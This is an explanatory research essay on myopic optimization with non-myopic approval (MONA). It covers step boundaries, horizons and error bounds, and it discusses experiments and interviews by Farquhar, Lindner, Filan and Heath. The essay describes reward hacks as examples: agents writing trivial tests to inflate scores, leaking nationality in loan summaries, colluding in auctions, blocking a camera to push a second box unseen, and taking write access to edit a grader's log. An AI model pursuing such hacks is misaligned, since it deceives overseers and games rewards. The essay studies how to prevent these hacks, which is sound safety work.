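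Lindner replied that even under strict grading, he would expect the model to start with reasonable tests and keep writing them, because nothing would push it away from them. He thought that the actual grader probably slightly favored comprehensive tests despite its instructions, and that this was the main reason for the result. He and his co-authors had not run a version that rewarded only correctness.

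He also pointed out that both methods used the same grader, so the grader can't have caused the difference between them. This supports the claim that later rewards taught the ordinary RL agents to hack. But Filan was asking about the MONA agents, and the only remaining explanations for their behavior are the grader and the model's habits.

Lindner and Filan disagree about how preparation for a hack would look to a realistic overseer. Lindner considered the grader a fair model of a person who cannot judge tests perfectly but would find it odd to see the same test ten times. He expected the preparation for most hacks to look at least somewhat worse than honest work, and under MONA a small difference is enough to discourage it. Filan accepted that the overseer need not be perfect in that case, but he worried about cases where the preparation looks just as good as honest work, because the outcome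 then depends heavily on what the model tries first.

Ambitious tests are easier to get wrong, so strict grading might make the agent prefer trivial ones rather than leave it indifferent. Both agents made such mistakes in the capitalization problem. Under the grader's rules, an agent that writes ten ambitious tests and gets one expected output wrong scores 0.93, while an agent that writes ten copies of one correct trivial test scores 1. A grader that followed its instructions exactly could therefore teach a MONA agent to write trivial tests just for the test score. This did not happen, which fits Lindner's guess about the grader, although the effect may also have been too weak to notice.

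A further experiment could settle much of this. The dataset contains a solution to every problem, so a program could check each test against the solution and reward correctness without favouring coverage. Researchers could also start MONA from a model that already writes trivial tests. The existing evidence on habits is limited. Farquhar and colleagues report in their blog post that MONA agents learned to write good tests even when their training included episodes with trivial ones, so encountering the hack was not enough to make them adopt it. In a gridworld, an agent that always hacked at first stopped doing so under MONA, but the approval there clearly favoured the intended behaviour.

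In the loan experiment, the agent's first step depended even more on habit. The penalties were so close to zero that the first step's reward was nearly the same for every text. In particular, nothing rewarded the MONA agent for including the facts it would need for its decision. When Filan asked why the agent still did so well, Lindner answered that each application contained only about five to ten relevant facts and the rewritten text had no length limit, so the agent could repeat most of them. He would expect worse decisions with long applications and short summaries, and in that case he would add approval for including the relevant information.

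Filan also wondered why nationality did not leak by accident. A text's wording could depend slightly on nationality even if the agent had no incentive to reveal it. The step boundary removes the incentive to plant such traces, but MONA still fully rewards the agent for using them in the second step. Lindner guessed that the training was not strong enough to find them, and said that stronger optimization might. He thought accidental leaks were more likely here, where the secret is one of two nationalities, than where an agent has to convey something more complex.

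### One boundary in a known place

Each experiment had a single step boundary, which the designers placed exactly between the preparation and the payoff. The researchers did not vary how much the agent did in each step. Because each task had only two steps, the optimization horizon was either one step or the whole task. The results show that a boundary in the right place can prevent a hack, but not how close together boundaries need to be when nobody knows where the hacks are.

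In a longer task, the preparation and the payoff may both fall within one step. Suppose they are a time $d$ apart, each step has length $L$, and the hack begins at a random point within a step. The chance that a boundary separates them is $d/L$ if $d$ is shorter than $L$, and 1 otherwise. For a gap of 20 minutes and steps of an hour, this is one in three. The real chance may be lower, because training would reinforce the hack whenever both parts fell within the same step, and the agent could learn to time it to fit.

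With only two steps, the overseer also has to look ahead by just one response. The experiments therefore cannot show how well approval replaces later rewards when an early step becomes useful only after dozens of others.

Farquhar and colleagues used much longer episodes in their auction task, where two language-model agents competed. They expected agents under ordinary RL to collude by letting the one with the higher spending limit win each auction at a very low price, and MONA agents to bid in each auction on its merits. Under ordinary RL, the agents tried several ways of colluding but eventually settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. There was therefore no lasting hack for the boundaries between auctions to prevent. The researchers attributed this to training two agents at once over long episodes.

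*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a later replication, covers only the gridworld and takes its main comparison of ordinary RL and MONA from the original data, so it does not fill the gap for language models. The gridworld is also the only setting where Farquhar and colleagues tried horizons between one step and the whole task.

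## Optimizing over several steps: the horizon setting and what happened when it was varied

A developer can also set the horizon between MONA's one step and ordinary RL's whole task, an approach Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia. They regard this choice as closely related to the choice of step size. If the step size is fixed, a longer horizon works much like a longer step. The agent usually becomes more capable, and it has more opportunity for multi-step hacks.

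### The objective for several steps

With a horizon of $h$ steps, the agent learns the policy that satisfies

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+h-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j,\pi(s_j)) \; + \; r^A\big(s_{i+h-1},\pi(s_{i+h-1})\big)\Big].$$

The sum is the return over $h$ steps, starting with the current one. The expectation is over the environment's responses and the agent's later actions, which follow the same policy $\pi$. The last term is the overseer's approval of the final step, which stands in for everything after it. Training therefore optimizes the agent's actions over the next $h$ steps and relies on the overseer to judge which end points are worth reaching.

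The formula in the MONA paper differs slightly. It sums $M+1$ rewards, from step $i$ to step $i+M$, and its approval is for the step after those. Elsewhere, though, the paper equates MONA with a horizon of 1. If $h$ instead counts the rewards, and the approval is for the last counted step, the mismatch disappears because $h=1$ gives exactly the MONA objective.

### A cut-off compared with a discount

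A separate horizon is useful because it excludes distant rewards entirely, whereas the discount factor in ordinary RL only reduces their weight. Suppose that a hack requires a preparatory action that lowers the agent's reward by 0.2 now and raises it by 1 ten steps later. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the later gain is discounted to $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, which is more than the initial loss, so ordinary RL learns the hack. Discounting alone removes the incentive only if $\gamma^{10} < 0.2$, which requires a $\gamma$ below about 0.85. A horizon of $h = 10$ or less gives the gain no weight even if $\gamma = 1$, because the gain comes in the eleventh reward, counting from the preparatory action.

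| Steps until a reward arrives | Weight at $\gamma = 0.95$ | Weight at $\gamma = 0.85$ | Weight with $h = 10$ and no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0 |

A discount strong enough to stop this hack also removes more than half the value of an honest investment whose reward comes after five steps. The cut-off leaves that investment at full value but gives no credit for one whose reward comes after ten steps, so the agent learns to make the ten-step investment only if the overseer approves of it.

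In general, if a preparation costs $c$ and gains $G$ after $d$ steps, discounting stops it only when

$$\gamma < (c/G)^{1/d}.$$

A developer who has not discovered the hack knows none of these three numbers. A cut-off requires only that $h \le d$, whatever the sizes of the initial loss and the later gain. Discounting works least well when preparation barely lowers the agent's score. In the invented scores for the coding task, writing trivial tests lowered the agent's score by 0.005 in the first step and raised it by 0.4 in the second, so $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.0125 to remove the incentive, which is almost fully myopic. If preparation doesn't lower the score at all, any $\gamma$ above 0 leaves an incentive for it.

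### Blocks and sliding windows

A developer can optimize over $h$ steps in two ways. One is to enlarge the step, which divides the trajectory into separate blocks of $h$ original steps. The other is to keep the original steps and credit each action with its own reward and the next $h-1$ rewards, so the window of credited rewards slides along the trajectory. The formula above describes a sliding window.

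In a run of twelve turns with $h = 4$, blocks group turns 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12. If the agent prepares a hack in turn 3 and benefits in turn 5, a block boundary separates the two, so the preparation gets no credit for the payoff. A sliding window that begins in turn 3 extends to turn 6 and includes the payoff. More generally, when the payoff comes $d$ turns after the preparation and $d$ is less than $h$, a sliding window always includes both, while blocks separate them if a boundary falls between them. When $d$ is $h$ or more, neither method gives the preparation direct credit. So for the same $h$, more hacks remain worthwhile to the agent with sliding windows than with blocks. Sliding windows also treat honest work more evenly, because they give an investment the same credit whichever turn it is made in, while blocks give an investment in the last turn of a block no credit for results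 in the next turn.

Because sliding windows overlap, a reward outside an action's window can still influence that action. Suppose a task has three steps and $h = 2$, ignoring approval.

- In step 1, the agent can give itself write access to a log file, at a cost of 0.2.
- In step 2, it can do honest work, which earns 0.5, or edit the log, which earns 0.4 with write access and 0.1 without.
- In step 3, a grader reads the log and gives 0.5 after honest work and 1 after an edited log.

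The window for step 2 covers steps 2 and 3. Over those steps, honest work earns 1.0, and editing the log earns 1.4 with write access or 1.1 without, so the agent learns to edit in either case. The window for step 1 covers only steps 1 and 2. Since the agent will edit the log, taking write access earns $-0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2$ and not taking it earns 0.1, so the agent learns to take it.

Now suppose the grader gives 0.5 whether or not the agent has edited the log. In step 2, honest work then earns 1.0 and editing at most 0.9, so the agent works honestly. In step 1, write access would reduce the reward from 0.5 to 0.3, so the agent doesn't take it. The grader's score in step 3 therefore affects what the agent learns in step 1 by changing the agent's behaviour in step 2, even though step 3 is outside step 1's window.

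Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this coupling and consider its effects hard to predict but "likely more benign than straightforward optimization". The example partly supports this view, because the chain needs a payoff inside each window. If write access had not made editing more rewarding in step 2 itself, the agent would have had no reason to give up reward to get it in step 1. An agent trained with ordinary RL would prepare for any sufficiently large final reward, even without such intermediate payoffs. Blocks avoid the coupling because no action in one block gets credit for anything that depends on a reward in the next. MONA with $h = 1$ avoids it for the same reason.

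The existing experiments do not all use the same variant. For horizons between 1 and the whole task, Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, a method that calculates exactly how much reward an agent can still collect from each state. It starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeats the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + V(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. After one update, $V(s)$ is the best reward available in one step. After $h$ updates, it is the best sum over $h$ steps. The researchers stopped after $h$ updates and had the agent take the best action according to the last one. Because the agent does this anew at every move, its window slides.

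This calculation assumes that the agent will carry out its plan to the end of the window, but the agent makes a new plan at the next move. Rewards outside the window therefore don't influence the current action, even indirectly. In the example with the log file, value iteration with $h = 2$ plans honest work for step 2, so the agent doesn't take write access in step 1. Once the agent reaches step 2, its window includes the grader's score, and it edits the log. The MONA paper treats $M$ steps of value iteration as equivalent to $M$-step myopia, but in this example they lead to different behaviour. The experiments with value iteration therefore don't test the coupling.

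When using neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues trained MONA only at $h = 1$, where blocks and sliding windows are the same. Heath splits runs into sub-episodes of at most $h$ steps, which are blocks, although the objective in his paper is a sliding sum. In a block of four moves, the first move can get credit for four rewards and the last for only one, an average of 2.5 rewards per move. A result for $h = 4$ from his training would therefore not be directly comparable with one from value iteration.

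### The Camera Dropbox gridworld

Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in Camera Dropbox, a gridworld based on a toy model that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. The standard version is a four-by-four grid with an agent, two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera to the right of the bottom row points along it towards the hole. The agent moves one cell at a time and can push boxes. Each run starts from a random arrangement in which no box is at the edge and the agent can still get every box into the hole.

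The designers want the agent to push exactly one box into the hole. The run ends when the camera sees this happen, or after 50 moves. The agent's training reward is 1 for each box in the hole and −0.01 for each move. The agent can get more reward by blocking the camera's view with one box, pushing the other into the hole unseen, and then pushing in the first. Pushing in one box earns less than 1, while pushing in both earns at least 1.5, even if it takes all 50 moves. An agent that maximizes the whole return will therefore choose the hack whenever it can complete it in time.

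To simulate an overseer, the researchers computed the best policy for a corrected reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They used the value of each position under this policy as approval. This overseer knows how to do the task properly but is poor at detecting hacks. Blocking the camera lowers a position's value mainly through any extra moves it takes, because the agent can still deliver one box as intended.

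For each horizon from 1 to 50, the researchers recorded how often the agent failed, delivered one box or delivered both, across the starting positions. With perfect approval and $h = 1$, the agent did not learn the hack. Hacking became more frequent as the horizon grew. With random errors in the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, it performed well without hacking in a middle range of horizons.

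As the horizon increased, the results went from failure to intended behaviour to hacking. Poor approval caused the failures at short horizons. The paper shades the three regions in its plots but doesn't give the horizons that separate them, which would apply only to this grid anyway.

The size of the errors explains much of the pattern. Under the intended policy, a position is worth 1 minus 0.01 for each move still needed, so a move in the right direction and a wasted move differ in approval by only 0.01 or 0.02. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.9. Even the smallest of these is at least 15 times the difference that should guide a one-step agent. A longer horizon helps because it includes the reward of 1 for a box, which is comparable in size to the noise.

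These errors are a crude model of a fallible overseer, because a person who misjudges one position will probably misjudge similar ones in the same direction. Heath lists correlated and adversarial errors among the conditions that future experiments should test.

Farquhar and colleagues also removed approval entirely. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the hack better than with very noisy approval. They do not explain the second result in detail. Random approval may send the agent on detours, some of which happen to block the camera.

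The three regions are easiest to explain in the case without approval. Suppose that from some starting position, the quickest honest delivery takes 8 moves and the whole hack takes 20. If $h$ is below 8, every plan within the window earns −0.01 per move, so the agent has no reason to prefer any direction. The window includes the reward for one box once $h$ reaches 8, and the rewards for both once it reaches 20, at which point the agent hacks. The number of moves each plan takes depends on the starting position, so the boundaries between the regions blur when the results cover all starting positions.

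The agent might start hacking at horizons well below $h = 20$, because at each step it looks $h$ moves ahead from its current position. One honest route pushes a box down into the bottom row and then left into the hole. While the box is in the bottom row, it blocks the camera. If the rest of the hack takes 12 moves from there, an agent with $h = 12$ will switch to the hack, although it could not have planned the whole hack from the start. The safe horizon therefore depends on the shortest remaining hack at any point along the honest route, as well as on the length of the whole hack.

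Farquhar and colleagues tested how the regions shift when the environment changes. Larger grids lengthened both the honest delivery and the hack, so each required a longer horizon, but the results were otherwise similar. In another version, they replaced the two boxes with four semi-translucent ones, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned it. They take this to mean that a developer can use larger steps if hacks are more complex, but add that in practice the developer will not know how complex the hacks are and should estimate cautiously.

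The range of good horizons therefore depends on how much longer the hack is than the honest solution. With perfect approval, the range begins at $h = 1$, and a longer horizon adds little except the risk of the hack. With poor approval, the range begins at a higher $h$, while the length of the hack still limits the upper end. If approval were poor and the hack short, there might be no good horizon, although this did not happen at the noise levels in the main experiment.

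When $h > 1$, the effect of the horizon also depends on what the approval measures. In the gridworld, the researchers added approval to the reward for every move, so a window of $h$ moves contains $h$ approvals, while the objective in the main text contains only one. Suppose that three moves raise the agent's prospects from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9. If approval is the improvement from each move, the three approvals add up to 0.4, the difference between the agent's final and initial prospects. The agent therefore gains nothing by taking a roundabout route to the same place.

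If approval is instead the level of the prospects after each move, the three approvals add up to 2.3, and an agent with a long horizon can collect more approval by staying in a promising position than by finishing the task. The MONA paper defines approval in words as an improvement but describes the gridworld approval as the level plus noise. With $h = 1$, both versions rank the available actions identically, because every action starts from the same position. A developer who extends the horizon and approves every step should therefore reward improvement.

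Value iteration also limits how far the results carry over to language models, because it considers every state and action. It finds the hack as soon as the hack fits within the horizon and increases the reward, whereas a neural network has to encounter the hack during training before it can learn it. The gridworld therefore shows at which horizons the incentive exists, but a trained agent might need a considerably longer horizon to find the hack. It might also need a longer horizon to become competent.

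Farquhar and colleagues trained neural networks in Camera Dropbox using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common RL algorithm, but they report this only for MONA with perfect approval and for ordinary RL, not for any intermediate horizon. On average over ten trials per method, MONA led to the intended behaviour and ordinary RL to the hack. An agent that always hacked before its MONA training unlearned the hack in about as many training steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the intended behaviour.

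### Heath's extension

Heath, an independent researcher, set out to replace the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. His version uses two simple classifiers trained on moves sampled from runs of the task. Given the time, the position and the move, one estimates the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The approval for a move is the first probability minus the second.

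This overseer relies on knowledge that MONA is supposed to work without. Someone has to identify which runs ended in a hack to train the hacking classifier, and the approval then discourages moves that tend to precede one. A success would show that MONA works with an imperfect, learned overseer, but not that it works when nobody can recognise the hack.

Heath compared his best run with learned approval to the results that Google DeepMind had released for the original PPO experiments.

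| Training | PPO steps | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, released data | About 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval, released data | About 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath reran the value iteration but did not train the PPO agents in the first two rows again at full length.

The best run with learned approval used $h = 1$ and classifiers trained on 512 examples. In about 88% of cases, the agent neither hacked nor behaved as intended, which means it put no box in the hole. Its average return under the corrected reward was −0.363. An agent that wanders for 50 moves without delivering a box earns −0.5, so the average fits an agent that mostly ran out of time. Heath also describes the main problem as too little training, not a return of hacking.

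The training was very short. A run in Camera Dropbox can last 50 moves, so 1,536 steps amount to about 31 full-length runs. Even the largest budget, 3,072 steps, is less than a three-hundredth of the original. An agent that can rarely deliver one box is unlikely to deliver two, whatever the overseer rewards. Heath makes this point too, and warns that the classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent behaviour. Training an agent with ordinary RL, using the same code for the same 1,536 steps, would be a better comparison. If that agent didn't hack either, we could learn nothing about MONA from the absence of hacking under learned approval.

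With longer training, the agent might learn the intended behaviour, or it might keep failing because the approval is too inaccurate. It might also find moves that the classifiers wrongly rate highly, some of which could lead to hacks. Most configurations ran with a single random seed, so even the 11.9% could be quite different in a repeat. Heath's code also differs from the original in its network, parallel environments and reward scaling, which makes comparing the percentages directly even less certain.

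Heath's experiments included horizons of 1 and 4, and he reports that no configuration with learned approval returned to strong hacking, but he gives no separate results for $h = 4$. Even with full training, this horizon would probably have been too short to test the danger. No box starts at the edge and the hole is in a corner, so the agent has to push each box at least once down and once to the left, and walk around the box between these pushes. The whole hack requires delivering both boxes, so it can't fit within four moves from the start.

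The agent could still benefit from $h = 4$ late in a hack that it had partly completed by chance. But to find out how long the horizon can be with a learned overseer, researchers would need to test horizons up to and beyond the length of the hack, with enough training for the agent to learn the task. Heath lists larger horizons and training runs near the original million steps as future work.

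## What longer steps add to capability

An agent may do better work with a longer step or horizon, which is the reason to accept one despite the hacks it can let in. An agent trained with short steps learns only long-range plans whose parts each look useful to the overseer. Suppose that in the eight-hour research task, splitting the data in an unusual way in the first hour would make the final comparison far more informative, but the overseer doesn't see why. If the whole task is one step, the agent may try this split by chance, write a better report and receive a higher reward. Training then makes the split more likely. With one-hour steps, the split gets no more approval than the usual one, so training doesn't favor it.

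Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent won't learn strategies that nobody understands, whether harmful or excellent. How much capability it loses depends on how well approval can replace the later rewards that training ignores.

### Imitation, MONA and ordinary RL on one scale

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about approval that comes from a value function. The value $V_\pi(s)$ of a state $s$ is an agent's expected return from there if it follows policy $\pi$ to the end of the task.

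Theorem C.3 concerns ideal approval. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy, one with the highest possible expected return. The overseer approves each action with the value, under $\pi^*$, of the state $s'$ that the action leads to. The MONA objective then becomes

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \Big( r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\pi^*}(s')\big] \Big).$$

This rule defines optimal behaviour, which is to choose the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and the most reward still achievable afterwards. An agent that follows it in every state is therefore optimal, although it is trained on only one step at a time. In the example with options A and B, ideal approval would be 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B. Adding immediate reward gives totals of 1.3 and 1.7, the same as under ordinary RL, so the agent learns to choose B.

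Farquhar and colleagues present this only as an existence proof, because an overseer who could supply such approval would already know the value of every position under perfect play. "Optimal" also means optimal under the task's own reward, including its mistakes. If B's later reward comes from a corrupted evaluation, ideal approval for B is still 1.0, and the MONA agent learns the hack. As Filan remarked to Lindner, approving actions by their exact value under the actual reward is the same as ordinary RL.

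Theorem C.4 replaces the optimal policy with an expert who may be far from optimal. Approval is now the return the expert would earn from the next state. According to the theorem, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert from every starting state.

To see why, suppose the agent makes the first decision and the expert makes all later ones. The agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and the expert's later return. The expert's own choice is among the options, so the result can't be worse than leaving everything to the expert. If the agent also makes the second decision, the expected return stays the same or rises, by the same reasoning. Repeating this for each later decision replaces the expert entirely without lowering the expected return.

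A third option, C, added to the earlier example shows what the agent gains over the expert and what it still misses.

| Option | Reward now | Expert's reward in the next step | Best possible reward in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Suppose the expert always chooses A out of habit and earns 1.3. An agent that imitates the expert perfectly also earns 1.3. A MONA agent compares totals of 1.3 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.5 for C, so it learns C, which the expert never thought of but would know how to follow up. Ordinary RL finds B, which yields 1.7, although the expert would not know how to follow it up.

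Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement over the expert, MONA as a one-step improvement, and ordinary RL as optimization over the full horizon without being tied to an expert. Making the step longer moves an agent closer to ordinary RL. If the two steps in the example were combined into one, even a myopic agent would learn B.

A developer could also try to increase capability by training repeatedly, using each new agent's measured returns as the approval for the next round. These repeated one-step improvements, known as policy iteration, eventually produce an optimal policy. But the approval would then depend on outcomes, which MONA rules out.

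### How much an error in approval can cost

Theorem C.4 requires the expert's true returns, whereas a real overseer can only estimate how things will turn out. Suppose that the overseer's estimate is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ from the true optimal value $V^*$. The agent optimizes the next $h$ rewards plus the overseer's estimate for the state at the end, and plans anew at every step. Its loss compared with an optimal agent is then at most

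$$V^*(s) - V_{\pi_h}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma^h\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $h = 1$, this is a standard lemma, which *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), a paper on planning with learned models, also uses. The overseer may overrate the result of one action by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the result of another by $\varepsilon$, so the agent may choose an action that is worse by $2\gamma\varepsilon$. The agent can make this mistake at every step, and summing the discounted losses gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

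*Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) shows that an agent planning $h$ steps ahead acts like a one-step agent whose value estimate has gone through $h-1$ rounds of value iteration. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the one-step bound extends to longer horizons with $\gamma^{h-1}\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$.

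Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, studied the same trade-off to train robots faster and derived a smaller bound, $2\gamma^h\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^h)$. Their proof assumes that a single policy can be optimal over the next $h$ steps from every state at once, which is not always possible. An agent that works in blocks of $h$ steps satisfies the same bound without this assumption, because the overseer's estimate affects its choices only once per block. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the two bounds are as follows.

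| Horizon $h$ | Planning anew at every step | Working in blocks of $h$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 |
| 10 | 24 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 0.17 |

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted return can't exceed 20, so a bound of 38 or 24 on the loss is uninformative. For an agent that replans at every step, the bound doesn't drop below 20 until $h = 14$. With $h = 1$, the overseer's error would have to stay below about 0.05, or a quarter of a percent of the range of possible returns, to guarantee a loss of no more than 2.

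Sun and colleagues give a small example in which a one-step agent loses as much as its bound allows. The agent moves between two rows of positions and can choose either row for its next turn. Each turn in the lower row carries a penalty of 1, and turns in the upper row carry none. If the overseer overrates the lower row by slightly more than 0.5 and underrates the upper row by as much, the lower row looks better and the agent always chooses it. With $\gamma = 0.95$, its total discounted penalty is 19, which is exactly the bound for an error of 0.5.

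An agent that plans two turns ahead and replans every turn avoids this problem completely, because the next turn's penalty falls inside its window and it stays in the upper row. An agent that plans in blocks of two turns avoids the lower row within a block but still enters it at the end of each, where only the overseer's estimate counts, so it incurs the penalty every second turn, about 9 in total. Although blocks have the smaller worst-case bound for a given $h$, a sliding window can therefore do better in a particular task.

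Tasks for language-model agents usually end after a limited number of steps, and developers may not discount at all. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026), a paper on control systems, gives the corresponding bound of $2N\varepsilon$ for one-step planning over $N$ steps. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) derives a similar result for an agent that plans $h$ steps ahead using a simplified description of its states. The possible loss in that case is proportional to the length of the task divided by $h$.

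In the eight-hour task, suppose the reward for the final report lies between 0 and 1 and the overseer's estimate at the end of each step is off by up to 0.05. Eight one-hour steps have seven internal boundaries, and each can add up to 0.1 to the loss, so the worst-case loss is 0.7. With 32 quarter-hour steps, the worst-case loss is 3.1, which is more than the whole reward, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The overseer would have to reduce the error to about 0.011 to bring the worst-case loss back to 0.7. Shorter steps therefore require a more accurate overseer, at least in the worst case, where every error adds to the loss.

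Sun and colleagues also measured the effect of the horizon in simulated control tasks. They trained an expert, fitted a value function to recordings of its runs, and then trained new agents with that function in place of an overseer. In four tasks with continuous movements, such as a hopping robot and a swimming one, agents trained with a one-step horizon learned very little. They needed a horizon of about 20 to 30% of the full task to perform well. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, one-step training did well on average. The necessary horizon depended on the accuracy of the value function, which was much lower in the continuous tasks. The percentages therefore do not carry over to language-model agents.

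All these bounds and results concern measured reward. $V^*$ is the highest return that any policy can earn, including by hacking. In Camera Dropbox, the values given by an overseer who values positions only for honest delivery therefore differ from $V^*$ by more than 0.5 wherever the agent can still complete the hack. This difference is part of $\varepsilon$, and a longer horizon corrects it like any other error. The bound doesn't distinguish the performance a developer wants from the performance they are trying to prevent.

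### Why a longer horizon can also do worse

Even measured reward does not always rise with the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step decision problem in which only the first choice matters. An agent with a horizon of 1 goes up and earns 91 over the three steps, while an agent with a horizon of 2 goes down and earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one, for example, produce these totals. Up is then better over one step (1 to −1), down is better over two (9 to −9), and up is better again over all three.

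The one-step agent was lucky, because the path that looked best in the short term was also best in the end. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that even the simple claim that less myopic training yields more reward holds only under strong assumptions about the tasks. The example doesn't include approval, though, and with ideal approval both agents would go up.

Errors in the agent's model of its environment are another reason to prefer a shorter horizon. A plan of fifty steps relies on fifty predictions, and an agent that searches for the best such plan tends to find one that looks better than it is because of errors in those predictions. Nan Jiang and colleagues examined in 2016 how the best planning horizon depends on the model's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues cite that work as a case where myopic optimization prevents overfitting, in which the agent learns accidental features of its training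 data that don't hold elsewhere.

The bounds take the same form. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) argues that looking several steps ahead protects against certain errors in the value estimate, but its analysis also has to allow for errors in the model. A lemma in *TD-M(PC)$^2$* makes the trade-off explicit for a horizon of $H$:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\Big[\,C(\epsilon_m, H, \gamma) + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H\xi\,\Big].$$

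Here $\xi$ is the error in the value estimate, and the weight on this error shrinks as $H$ grows. $C$ represents errors in the model, and $\epsilon_p$ is what the agent loses by failing to find the best plan over $H$ steps. An agent trained in the real environment has no model error, but long plans are still harder to find. Sun and colleagues point out that a shorter horizon makes the training signal less noisy. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum within 200 steps, agents with horizons of 50 and 100 clearly outperformed ordinary RL. Part of that advantage came from the expert's value function, which the ordinary RL agents did not have.

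Gradual training raises a further difficulty, which Efroni and colleagues illustrate with a tightrope. A hesitant policy never steps onto the rope and earns nothing, while a confident one walks across and reaches the goal. A mixture of the two sometimes steps onto the rope and then hesitates, and the resulting falls can make it worse than never trying. Efroni and colleagues prove that moving a policy part of the way towards its one-step improvement never lowers its value, but moving it part of the way towards a multi-step improvement can. Neural networks learn by many small changes, so a plan that earns reward only when the agent carries out all of it may be hard to learn. However, policy-gradient training doesn't mix policies in exactly this way, so the theorem identifies a possible obstacle but doesn't predict how often it occurs.

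### AlphaGo's move 37

The most discussed example of what MONA might give up is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Top players at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder, but after the game they recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a human overseer could not have predicted how good the move was, and that finding it with MONA would be "difficult, if not impossible".

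Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that move 37 is a good example. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played it, and the video shows him returning and thinking hard about the move instead of dismissing it. Commentators called it unusual but seemed to partly understand it. Filan says no human would have played the move, but an overseer only has to recognise a good move, not invent it.

Lindner replied that a human expert's value function would probably not rate the move highly, because it differs so much from how people play. Filan agreed that this would be true of a strong amateur but thought that a top player in 2016 might have rated it highly. Lindner added that a team of experts could debate the move at length before giving its approval.

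Filan also conceded that the observers did not see why move 37 was the best move. A myopic agent learns to take the action with the highest rating, so an overseer who finds a move only respectable will not teach the agent to play it. The reactions he describes show that experts would soon have stopped rating move 37 as a blunder, but not that they would have rated it above every familiar alternative.

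Filan thinks some of the openings discovered by Go programs are better examples. Human players thought certain opening moves were bad and could not see their mistake from the move alone. They expected to have a good answer, but the program played a reply they hadn't considered. After this happened a few times, they understood that the opening was sound. Filan estimates that looking ahead ten moves is often enough to see this, in a game of about 200 moves. If he is right, a horizon of about 5% of the game would recover many of the discoveries that one-step training with human approval would miss.

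Filan proposed replacing such guesses with data by training a program like AlphaGo with MONA, using the value function of a 5-dan amateur as the approval. A 5-dan amateur is a good player but far weaker than professionals or modern programs. The experiment would measure how much stronger the agent becomes than its overseer. An existing program of that strength could provide the approval instead of a person, perhaps with a few moves of lookahead. Lindner liked the idea and noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist, though Filan expects the training to need a lot of computing power.

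By Theorem C.4, the agent in such an experiment will be at least as strong as the amateur if the value function correctly predicts how games would go with the amateur playing. The experiment would measure how much stronger it gets, and repeating the training with horizons of 1, 10 and 50 moves would also measure how much a longer horizon adds. Go is well suited to this because its reward can't be hacked, so a higher win rate means better play. For the same reason, the experiment would not measure how much a longer horizon reduces safety. Farquhar and colleagues point out that where the reward may be wrong, a strategy nobody understands could be a brilliant discovery or a hack, and people can't rely on being able to tell which.

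### Whether short steps can compete

Developers will use short steps only if the resulting agents are good enough. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, said he was "somewhat skeptical" of the idea. Another commenter asked why companies weren't already using the method if it produced capable agents. Shah declined to speculate about companies' reasons but didn't accept that their inaction proved much. He added that developers had little reason to use MONA at the time, because it often lowers measured reward and serious reward hacking was still rare.

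The main argument for competitiveness is that judging a plan is easier than producing one. Lindner told Filan that he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it is a great idea that he would not have come up with himself. He therefore expects that his feedback could train an agent to be much better at research than he is, and that feedback from better researchers could improve it further. His example shows that people can recognise ideas they find promising, but not how often those ideas succeed, which people have to predict when they approve a plan.

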